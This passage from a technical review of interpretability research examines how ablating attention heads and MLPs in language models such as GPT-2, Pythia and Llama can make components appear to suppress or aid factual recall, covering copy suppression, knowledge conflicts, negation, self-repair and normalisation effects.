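Several components can also suppress recall together, with no single head responsible. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, most heads add common tokens and the MLP pushes the residual stream towards an average over the vocabulary. To counter both effects at once, Lv and colleagues masked the last layer's attention to the first token and subtracted a fixed vector from the residual stream. This vector was the constant term in their fit of the MLP's output. It pointed roughly from the capital's unembedding vector towards an average of all tokens, weighted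 by how often each occurs in the training text.

A sweep over single heads would probably miss this, for three reasons. First, many heads contribute, so removing one leaves most of the effect. Second, these heads can reduce the answer's probability by raising its competitors' logits without lowering its own, and a logit difference between two cities wouldn't register that. Third, these heads attend mostly to the first token, so mean ablation would barely change their output, and even ablating all of them this way might appear to do nothing. Zero ablation or blocking attention would be more revealing.

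Lv and colleagues point out that an earlier study described the last layers as a phase in which the answer keeps its place. That study missed the effect because it tracked the answer's rank, and an answer can stay ranked first while its probability falls. Lv and colleagues found that the probability fell both with and without solved examples in the prompt, although it fell less with them. They report the same pattern in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B.

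Their intervention raised the average probability of the correct capital almost fivefold, but some of that gain may not come from removing suppression. With the first token masked, a head that had barely attended to "France" would attend to it much more, and might add new support for the answer. The mechanism is also not specific to facts, since a push towards common tokens should reduce confidence in any unusual answer, right or wrong.

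### Suppression that produces the right answer

To answer some questions well, a model has to suppress answers it has already given. If it is asked for three cities in the United States, for example, it has to avoid repeating "Los Angeles". Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer such questions about cities in a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor. They analysed only the cases in which the model gave three different correct answers, which were about 70% of the city questions but between 10% and 15% of the song and film questions.

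The model promotes all the answers at every step and lowers those it has already given, rather than recalling a different city each time. Yan and Jia decoded the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at the last position. In the middle layers, attention brought in information about the subject. MLPs from the middle layers onwards raised the logits of all three answers, including the ones already used. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the first answer's logit when the model was producing the second answer, and lowered the logits of both earlier answers when it was producing the third. The MLPs also lowered the logits of answers already given.

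The MLPs must get information about earlier answers from attention. Yan and Jia tested this by blocking attention from the last position to the earlier answers and measuring how the MLPs' outputs changed. They conclude that attention starts the suppression and the MLPs amplify it. The MLPs also use the earlier answers to promote new ones.

In a separate test, they added noise to the earlier answers and then restored the original output of selected components. The most effective restorations raised the probability of the model's original next answer by around 0.55 or more. Adding noise to the subject gave a similar result, so the model depends heavily on both the subject and the earlier answers.

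Suppose a researcher removed the late suppressing heads while the model was producing its second city, and scored the logit of "Los Angeles". The logit would rise. "Los Angeles" is a true answer to the question, so the heads would seem to have been suppressing a true fact, even though the model needs that suppression to give a new one. Scoring the remaining correct cities would probably give the opposite result. (The main analysis combines all the heads in each layer, so it shows that attention suppresses earlier answers but doesn't show how much any single head contributes.)

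*Copying Before Suppression* reports single-head measurements on the Mary and John task for the three heads in fully trained Pythia models that attend to the repeated name and lower its logit.

| Model | Head | Attention to the repeated name | Output along that name's direction | Fall in logit difference when replaced | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 93% | −6.22 | 2.66 | 78% |
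| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 34% | −2.10 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 53% | −7.27 | 1.59 | 99% |

The head in Pythia-1B writes most strongly against the wrong name, yet replacing it does the least damage. Attribution alone would therefore have misranked the heads' importance. The replacement was an average over prompts and positions, so it may retain some of the head's usual suppression. Other components may also make up for the loss.

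The same models show the opposite combination early in training. After 1,000 to 2,000 of their 143,000 training steps, they gave the repeated name a higher logit than the correct one, and replacing a selected group of heads improved the logit difference by 0.29 to 0.80. These heads count as suppressing under the definition based on removal, but they lowered the logit difference by promoting the wrong name. To confirm this, the experimenters substituted the other name only in what the heads read at the repeated name's first mention. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, as expected if they copy what they read. A similar swap would be a good test for a head suspected of copy suppression, since the token whose logit it lowers should change with the token it reads.

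To test whether the suppressing head's weights were enough to change the behaviour, the experimenters copied its fully trained weights into the early version of each model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85 in Pythia-160M and also went from negative to positive in the other two models. The copied weights closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model. This is stronger evidence than removal alone, because it shows that adding the trained head produces much of the effect that is lost when the head is removed. The prompt still supplies the answer in this task, so the result shows how suppression can support a correct choice rather than how it affects stored facts.

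### Writers and cancellers

Suppressing heads and aiding heads can also act on the same task and hide each other's effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied this in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. (A different Wang was lead author on *Interpretability in the Wild*.) The study covers heads that are candidates for building a function vector, a combination of head outputs that carries the task shown by examples in a prompt.

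The tasks are synthetic. Each prompt gives four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. One family of rules uses comparisons, such as whether the two digits add up to more than 7, and the other uses whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Two families of rules and three models give six settings.

Wang kept the choice of heads separate from the final test:

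1. On 192 prompts, direct logit attribution produced a shortlist of 20 to 30 heads per setting.
2. On 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules, Wang intervened on each head's direct path. Heads that moved the score towards the right label by at least 5% of the gap between the two prompts became "writers". Heads that moved it away by at least 5% became "cancellers".
3. On 500 held-out prompts, Wang removed each group as a whole.

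This produced 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six settings, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks. Writers put 34–52% of their attention on the example labels. Cancellers put 9–17 percentage points less there and more on the comma and space that separate items. But for 20 of the 27 cancellers, most of the contribution came from the examples and the question rather than the punctuation or the first token, so attention was a poor guide to what they wrote. In each setting, Wang took the canceller with the most negative attribution and shuffled what it read among the positions while keeping its attention weights fixed. This removed 52–83% of its negative contribution, so the suppression depended on the content of the prompt.

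Removing the cancellers raised the right label's log-probability relative to the wrong label's in every setting, under both zero and mean ablation, but its effect on accuracy was less consistent.

| Rules and model | Intact accuracy | Cancellers zeroed | Cancellers mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | 54.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Comparison, 1B | 57.6% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Comparison, 1.4B | 60.8% | 65.4% | 62.8% |
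| Divisibility, 410M | 55.6% | 59.0% | 58.4% |
| Divisibility, 1B | 54.6% | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 56.2% | 59.8% | 56.0% |

Zeroing the cancellers added 2.4 to 6.8 points, while mean ablation changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. The models were already poor at these tasks, and a simple bias towards one letter might explain part of the gain. If the digits are drawn evenly and each letter keeps its meaning, the "not divisible" label is right about 71% of the time, and the negative label in the comparison family about 61%. Any removal that pushed the model towards the more common letter would then raise accuracy without helping it apply the rule. Mean-ablating the writers, which are supposed to help, also raised accuracy on all three divisibility settings, by up to 8.8 points. Such a bias affects the paired test in the second step less, because a head that always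 favours the same letter writes the same thing in both prompts.

The effects of the two groups can cancel out. In the smallest model, on the comparison rules, zeroing the writers lowered the log-probability difference by 0.25, zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and zeroing both left it unchanged. A researcher who only removed the whole set together would have concluded that these heads don't matter. Selecting the top 20 heads by absolute effect would also have missed nearly all of one group. On the comparison rules, the top 20 included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On divisibility, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

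Wang then tested the groups from the 410-million-parameter model on other tasks, including country–capital prompts with four solved examples. Zeroing one group of cancellers raised the correct capital's logit by 0.14, and zeroing the other raised it by 0.23. These prompts are the experiment's closest test of factual recall, but Wang measured the answer's raw logit, so the increases don't show that recall improved.

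The cancellers that suppressed the right label on the comparison rules strongly supported the right word on antonyms, where zeroing them lowered its logit by 1.56.

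## When the prompt contradicts, negates or forbids the stored fact

In a conflict prompt such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", the model's weights support "Paris" while the text supports "Rome". The researcher picks the foil for a plain prompt, but here the foil is "Rome", which is already in the prompt, and heads that copy words from the text raise its logit. Removing one of those heads can raise the score for "Paris" just by reducing the support for "Rome", even if the head carries no information about France.

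Suppose stored knowledge gives "Paris" a logit of 5 and "Rome" a logit of 3. Copying heads add 4 to the logit of whichever city the prompt states, and one head that suppresses copying subtracts 2.5 from it.

| City stated in the prompt | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference | Difference without the suppressing head | Apparent role of that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | None |
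| "Rome" | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | Aiding |
| "Paris" | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | Suppressing |

The head follows the same rule throughout, regardless of which answer is true. The copying heads get the opposite labels. When the prompt states "Rome", removing them raises the score for "Paris", so they count as suppressing heads.

### Scaling one head on false capitals

Before they intervened on any head, Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appears in the training text of the Pythia models. The models gave the memorised capital more often for common countries. They repeated the false city from the prompt less often when that city was common, so they were less likely to repeat Beijing than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory. So the balance between the two answers, which a head can shift, depends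 on how common both places are in the training text.

Yu and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to shortlist some of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B. They multiplied each candidate's value vectors by a factor α, with negative values reversing the head's output. The strongest result came from setting α to −0.7 for L15H7, a head that normally promotes the memorised capital.

| L15H7 | Answers with the false city | Answers with the memorised capital |
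|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 43% |
| Reversed | 86.2% | 4% |

The paper's abstract puts the share of false-city answers after the reversal at 88%, slightly above the 86.2% in its results section. (The unchanged model named neither city in 31% of its answers, although Yu and colleagues describe the models as naming one of the two at least 80% of the time.)

Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If L15H7 adds 1.0 to the memorised capital's lead, removing it takes away 1.0, while setting α to −0.7 takes away 1.7. The fall to 4% is therefore a poor estimate of what the model would do without the head.

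The reversal also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number beginning with "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, out of 62,992. Of those 57,440 answers, 92% (about 52,800) went on to name the false city, and they account for nearly all of the roughly 54,300 answers that named it. Much of the effect may therefore come from the model repeating the prompt's sentence from the beginning. Yu and colleagues similarly suspect that turning the head down leads the model to copy the prompt, but they did not test this.

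To see what L15H7 writes, they split the product of its value and output matrices into separate directions and decoded each one into tokens. Many directions gave related place names, such as Italy and Naples or Japan and Tokyo. The head seems specific to geography rather than to true statements in general. When they applied the same scaling on CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, both the memorised and the false answers became less common and invalid answers more common. A second head, L11H11, had a similar effect on capitals, but its weights showed no such readable pattern.

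Strengthening L15H7, which should help recall, raised the memorised share only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough because MLPs also store facts.

### Boosting attention to the false word

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, had more success in increasing factual answers. They built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact that followed the pattern "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of them.

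A few heads account for most of the competition between the false word and the fact. L9H6 and L9H9, two of the name movers from the task with Mary and John, supply 65% of layer 9's push towards the false word. L10H7 and L11H10, the two negative name movers, supply 33% and 37% of the model's total attention contribution in favour of the fact. McDougall and colleagues documented copy suppression in L10H7.

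All these heads attend strongly to the false word, including the two that favour the fact, L10H7 and L11H10. Those two contribute −1.13 and −1.05 to the false word's logit, by far the lowest values of any heads in the model. Their contributions to the true word's logit are below the average for their layers, so they do not promote the fact. "Apple" gains on "Google" because these heads lower "Google" more.

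When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, so the heads aid factual recall on conflict prompts. A replication, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reports almost the same figures, 412 and 65 answers out of 10,000, for an intervention that only sets the two heads' attention to the false word to zero. Either the heads help entirely through their attention to that word, or the original ablation made this same change.

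Ortu and colleagues then did the reverse, multiplying the attention to the false word by 5. In GPT-2 small, factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised them from 30% to 50%. They had tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Such a large factor can push a head outside its normal range. If the multiplication comes after the softmax, as the formula suggests, a factor of 5 turns an attention weight of 0.3 into 1.5, although a head's weights normally add up to 1. In the replication, a factor of 100 left only 70 factual answers out of 10,000, because the model mostly produced neither the factual nor the false word. A control in the same paper makes the result at moderate factors more convincing. Boosting random heads in the same layers by factors of up to 10 left the model mostly repeating the false word.

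### Removing groups of heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed heads instead of strengthening them as Ortu and colleagues had. They tested eight models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and kept only the questions about capitals that a model answered correctly when the prompt contained no false statement.

They first traced where each answer comes from in GPT-2 XL. Blocking the last position's attention to the false capital made the memorised answer more probable, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the same sentence made that answer less probable. The false sentence therefore supplies the false capital through its last word, but its subject also helps the model retrieve the true one.

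Jin and colleagues ranked heads using path patching. To score how much each head contributed to using the prompt, they replaced the false capital with a placeholder for an unknown word, swapped in one head's output from that version at a time, and measured how far the false answer's lead in probability fell. They scored support for memory in a similar way. They then zeroed the heads that worked most against the answer they wanted, choosing the number of heads on a development set.

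Averaged over the eight models, removing one group of heads raised the share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing a different group raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads can therefore push the same model toward either kind of answer, and which heads look harmful depends on which answer the researcher prefers.

The questions were filtered to those each model answered correctly without a false statement, so an intervention that merely hid that statement would score 100%. One would therefore expect a rise to 93.7% from cutting the route by which the false capital reaches the output. The rise gives no reason to think that the removed heads suppress facts on plain prompts.

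Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only the capitals relation, then tested them on three other relations. The table shows the percentage of memorised answers before and after removal.

| Relation | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 59.2 → 97.9 | 37.5 → 93.3 | 46.3 → 98.1 |
| Official language | 42.2 → 74.4 | 41.5 → 63.3 | 18.8 → 73.7 |
| Country | 37.2 → 50.9 | 54.0 → 58.9 | 52.9 → 76.9 |
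| Continent | 41.5 → 53.1 | 43.2 → 75.1 | 30.9 → 90.5 |

They conclude that they found universal memory and context heads. The gains transfer to the new relations, but they range from 5 to 60 points, and all four relations are geographical. A test on sports or companies would be more informative, because the head Yu and colleagues found wrote place names and failed on CounterFact.

Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from the prompt raised its use of the false capital from 40.8% to 87.5%, compared with 68.9% when heads were removed. But telling it to answer from memory cut memorised answers from 59.2% to 12.5%. Removing heads can increase memorised answers, which prompting failed to do, at least in this older model. Jin and colleagues caution that they did not examine what else the models lose when these heads are removed.

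### What the replications found

*Competition of Mechanisms* did not settle whether L10H7 and L11H10 suppress words that the model treats as false or any word that it is about to repeat. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* separated the two explanations by replacing the false word in each prompt with the true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppress only words that the model treats as false, they should not suppress "Apple" here.

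Boosting the heads made both models give the true answer less often. GPT-2 small's rate fell as the factor rose, to under 90% at a factor of 5 and under 70% at 10. Pythia-6.9B's rate also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". This is good evidence for general copy suppression, because the same intervention had raised factual answers and only the stated word had changed.

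L10H7 therefore helps the true answer on one kind of prompt and hurts it on another, as in the toy example. The second result comes from strengthening the heads, so the effect of removing them is inferred. The model can also read the answer in the prompt without recalling it, so the test measures whether the model produces a true answer rather than factual recall in the strict sense. Even with these limitations, the results count against the idea that the head detects falsehoods.

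The replication also found that many prompts gave the answer away. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Honda Aviator" does when the question is who makes it. With attention boosted tenfold, GPT-2 small behaved very differently on the two groups:

| GPT-2 prompts | True answer | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the subject | 71% | |
| Answer does not appear in the subject | 23% | 45% |

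When the prompt didn't contain the correct answer, suppressing the false word led the model to produce something else about twice as often as the fact. Pythia-6.9B's results depended less on prompts that contained the answer. Only 2,855 of its 10,000 prompts did, and on the rest the boost still raised factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

Leaks may also help explain why Yu and colleagues found it so hard to make the model give memorised answers more often. A country's name seldom contains its capital, so when the false city's influence is weakened, the prompt usually has no other answer to copy. Ortu and colleagues point instead to their own wider range of topics, different prompts and more precise intervention, which may also matter.

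Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, independently confirmed that the same two heads dominate in GPT-2 small. (They call the fivefold boost an "ablation", so a reader could mistake their results for removals.) They also found that, without the false statement, the true word was the top prediction on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. Ortu and colleagues had described the prompts as filtered to include only those the model completes correctly in that case. On nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, then, a gain in "factual recall" concerned a fact that the model did not rank first even without the false statement.

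The main effect held on a stricter selection of 6,098 prompts, where the boost raised the factual share from 5% to 46%. The effect varied widely by subject. Two categories, vehicles and computers, supplied over half of the original GPT-2 dataset, mostly as questions about which company makes a product whose name begins with the company's. After the boost, factual answers outnumbered false ones only in those two categories and one for internet and telecoms. A test on another dataset, MQuAKE, showed little change in most categories, but only 228 of its prompts passed the filters.

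The wording of the prompt also mattered. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" lowered the factual share after the boost to 31%, while "Validate" raised it to 50%. Asking a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of repeating the sentence had a larger effect, raising GPT-2 small's factual share to about half without any intervention.

| 4,329 question prompts | Unchanged | Attention boosted |
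|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False answer | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

Dotsinski and colleagues report a rise from 49.8% to 94.0%, which leaves out the answers in the last row. Across all prompts, the share of true answers rose to 63.5%. The boost cut false answers by 1,996 but raised true answers by only 593. Other words made up the difference, which is what copy suppression would produce when the stored fact is not the next strongest candidate.

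In a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, one head, L27H20, strongly favoured the false word, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Disabling L27H20, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, had only a mild effect, with the factual share rising from 15% to 22%. The choice between the fact and the false word may depend on more heads in this model, or direct attribution may miss the heads that matter.

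### One head can carry both answers

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts* (2025) argues that a single head can carry both stored and stated information, so heads don't always divide into memory heads and context heads. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the "Paris" logit by reading "France" and 1.2 to the "Rome" logit by reading the false statement. Removing it lowers the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by only 0.3, so the head looks almost irrelevant. On a prompt where the copied part is slightly larger than the recalled part, removing the head raises the difference instead.

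The overall effect of some heads in Pythia-6.9B changes in this way. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, direct attribution for L24H5 favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Its average over the whole dataset is 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so anyone ranking heads by average effect would discard it. In GPT-2 small, the leading heads varied in strength between categories but kept the same sign.

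*Taming Knowledge Conflicts* runs the model twice. The first run has no intervention and records the outputs of chosen heads. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs to steer the model towards memory or towards the prompt. In a single run, changing an early head could alter what the method adds at a later one, because the later head reads the changed stream. Using outputs recorded in the first run prevents this. The method still depends on finding heads whose net effect is reliable, and it does not separate the part of a head's output that comes from the stored fact from the part that comes from the prompt. Direct attribution by source token can partly separate them, although an earlier layer may already have mixed the two at the token being read.

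### Negation

The prompt "What is not the capital of Spain?" makes the stored answer, "Madrid", wrong. If "Madrid" is still scored as the correct answer, a head that helps the model follow the question will look like one that damages recall.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on such questions, including the commercial systems GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37–71% of the time. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

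The internal analysis mainly used Gemma 3-12B-IT, an open instruction-tuned model, and covered cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. Information about the negation first reached the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8–11. It then reached the last position around layers 22–25, where it shifted the residual stream in a similar direction whatever the question. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

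Yoon and colleagues used training examples to rank later heads by how much their attention from the last position changed under negation, then tested the top five on held-out prompts. On each negated prompt, they replaced the five heads' outputs with those from the plain version of the question. This moved the model's preference back towards the original answer more than the same replacement did for five random sets with matching numbers of heads in each layer. They measured preference as the gap in log-probability between the new and original answers, which does not by itself show which answer's log-probability changed.

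L31H13 shows how some of these heads work. On the plain question, it attends to "Spain" and supports "Madrid". In successful cases, negation cut its attention to such words from 36.3% to 8.6%. On the negated prompt, the head mostly stops retrieving "Madrid" rather than writing against it.

This can make the head's label depend on the replacement value. Replacing the head's output with its output on the plain question strengthens "Madrid", so it counts as a suppressing head under that form of resample ablation. Removing what it still reads from "Spain" should weaken "Madrid", which would make it an aiding head. Yoon and colleagues ran a version of the second test on negated prompts where the model had wrongly repeated its answer. Removing the selected heads' contributions from words like "Spain" lowered the repetition rate from 100% to 94.9%.

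That small fall also shows that the heads account for only part of the behaviour. Other heads promote the right category of answer, such as cities, while some MLP units promote particular members of it, such as "Paris". In the same failed cases, doubling the change that negation caused in the selected MLP units lowered the repetition rate to 58.6%, and adding the intervention on the heads lowered it only to 57.6%. The MLP units do not reliably adapt to the answer that the question excludes. When they promote the original answer, they can make the failure more likely.

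Yoon and colleagues attribute failures to a correction that is present but too weak. In failed cases, L31H13's attention to words like "Spain" still fell, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. They contrast this with an earlier account by Zhou and colleagues (2026), who used a controlled family of templates and attributed failures to late-layer attention overriding the negation. Both processes could occur, since Yoon's account concerns the strength of the correction and Zhou's concerns what competes with it.

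### When an instruction forbids the answer

*Forbidden Facts* (2023) studies a more direct demand for suppression. Llama-2 has to complete a factual statement truthfully, but an instruction forbids the correct answer, and the model often gives a wrong one. The experiment divides the model into 1,057 components and ranks them by how much they help suppress the correct answer. That total matches the 7-billion-parameter version's 1,024 heads, 32 MLPs and starting vector.

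In Llama-2, about 35 components, or 3% of the total, are enough to reproduce the suppression reliably. They do not share one clean mechanism, and many follow crude rules that only roughly match the instruction. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, two heads supply about 70% of the attention contribution against the false word. Because Llama-2 spreads the suppression over more components, removing one head at a time could miss it.

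Copying is also hard to rule out here. An instruction that names the forbidden word puts that word in the prompt, so a head that suppresses copying can act on it whether or not it is the correct answer. One control is to forbid an incorrect word of the same kind. A component that suppresses whichever word the instruction names is responding to the text, while one that suppresses the correct answer under both instructions may be responding to the stored fact.

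## How the rest of the model responds to a removal

Removing a head may change what later heads and MLPs write. If the change more than makes up for the loss of an aiding head's contribution, the score rises and the head looks like a suppressing head.

### Adding up the two parts

**total effect = direct effect + induced effect**

The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the score. The induced effect is the later components' contribution in the intact run minus their contribution after the removal.

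Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the answer's logit, and later suppressors respond to the strengthened answer by subtracting 1.5. After the head's removal, they subtract only 0.8. The induced effect is −1.5 − (−0.8) = −0.7, so the total effect is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the answer's logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. If the suppressors had subtracted 1.2 less after the removal, the logit would have risen by 0.2.

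Conversely, removing a head that writes −1.0 strengthens the answer, and the later suppressors may then suppress it more strongly.

| Head's direct effect | Change in later components | Change in the answer's logit | Total effect | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Aiding |
| +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Suppressing |
| −1.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Suppressing |
| −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Aiding |

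The label matches what the head writes only when the response is smaller than the direct effect.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured direct and total effects on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They name CounterFact as the source of the prompts, but the number matches the smaller known-facts set from the same project. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last position with that layer's output on 15 other prompts. The score was the mean-centred logit of the token the intact model ranked first.

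They expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect, because the removal might also break later components. In most layers it did less. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the leading token than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

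The late MLPs, by contrast, lowered the logit of the leading token in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, as in the first row of the table above. Attention supplied more of the response to early removals, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

The response was also fairly regular in layer 23, where a straight line relating it to the direct effect explained 92% of the variation between prompts. The slope was below one in every layer after the thirteenth, so on average the model made up for only part of the loss. Such partial compensation would make an aiding layer look weaker without making it look suppressing.

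McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that two very different arrangements can hide a component's role. Suppose component A adds 2.0 to the answer:

- If component B always subtracts whatever A adds, the answer gains nothing from the pair, whether or not A is there. This is erasure.
- If B adds 2.0 only when A is missing, the answer gains 2.0 either way. This is self-repair in the strict sense.

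Removing A leaves the output unchanged in both arrangements. Measuring B in the intact model distinguishes them, because B contributes −2.0 in the first and nothing in the second. Most researchers, however, use "self-repair" for any response that offsets the damage, including weaker erasure.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup behaviour in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. Their experiment is less informative about individual heads, because it measured whole layers, and the heads in a layer may respond in different ways. It also tracked the token that the model ranked first, which is not always the right answer.

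### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then measured the logit of the correct next token. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text.

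Their measure is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. (They and McGrath and colleagues subtract the intact score from the ablated one, the opposite of the convention used here.)

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each had its largest direct effect. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose after the removal. An aiding head can therefore appear to suppress recall on particular prompts, even if the model undercompensates on average. A researcher who studies only the prompts where removal helped will tend to select these cases.

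For many heads, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have one clean explanation.

Later components can also respond to a removal by lowering the logit further. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and its removal lowers the logit by 0.9, changes in later components account for the other 0.4. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage but don't study it. Removing early components seems particularly likely to cause it. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had a large total effect, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

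Part of the self-repair came from individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. These neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. When they removed L30H8 in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they examined. That is a large share for one of the layer's 11,008 neurons.

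They don't give an overall percentage for MLP neurons. It would be hard to interpret because many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so the largest positive changes could add up to more than the layer's whole response. The responsible neurons also differed between prompts. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was greatest. Freezing a neuron found on one prompt will therefore rarely remove the response on others.

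### When the final normalisation changes the score

The final normalisation can change the logits even if every later head and MLP writes what it wrote before. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, because heads tend to write in the same directions as other components. The divisor $\sigma$ then falls, which makes all the remaining contributions larger.

If $\sigma$ falls from 10 to 8, an otherwise untouched logit difference grows from 2.0 to 2.0 × 10/8 = 2.5. In general, let $s$ be the intact logit difference and $D$ the head's direct effect. If the replacement contributes nothing and no other component responds, the new difference is

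$$s' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(s-D)$$

where $\sigma'$ is the divisor after the removal. For a positive $s$, the score rises whenever

$$D < s\left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the divisor falls from 10 to 8, the threshold is one fifth of the lead. A head that contributes 0.3 to a lead of 2.0 is below that threshold, so removing it raises the lead to 1.7 × 1.25 = 2.125, even though the head helped the answer.

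A drop from 10 to 8 is much larger than one head would normally cause. Rushing and Nanda report that zeroing a last-layer head in Pythia-160M can shrink the stream by around 5%. Even that much shrinkage matters when the lead is large. If the right answer is 10 logits ahead of the foil, a head could add almost 0.5 to that lead and still appear to suppress the right answer.

Pythia models make it possible to isolate the effect of the final normalisation. The attention heads and the MLP in each layer read the same stream, so no other head or MLP can compensate when a last-layer head is removed. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one such head, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been contributing to it. The rise must have come from the final normalisation rescaling the stream.

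The choice of replacement affects how often this happens. For L11H2 in the same model, on the tokens where it contributed most, removal shrank the divisor in the following share of cases:

| Replacement | Tokens on which the divisor shrank |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Zero ablation also caused the largest changes in some heads, though in others all three methods had similar effects.

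Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as 30% of self-repair, a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and self-repair is 0.6, the first reading gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.18. They looked only at tokens where the head's direct effect was large, and they clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging because some values were extreme. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise share.

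Rescaling widens the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits, whichever is higher. So if removing a head improves the logit difference only on facts the model already gets right, rescaling is a likely cause. If some wrong answers become right, something else must have changed as well.

### Components that work through the scale

Some neurons seem to act mainly by changing the size of the stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. (Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens.) These neurons write large vectors, but in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so their output barely changes any logit directly.

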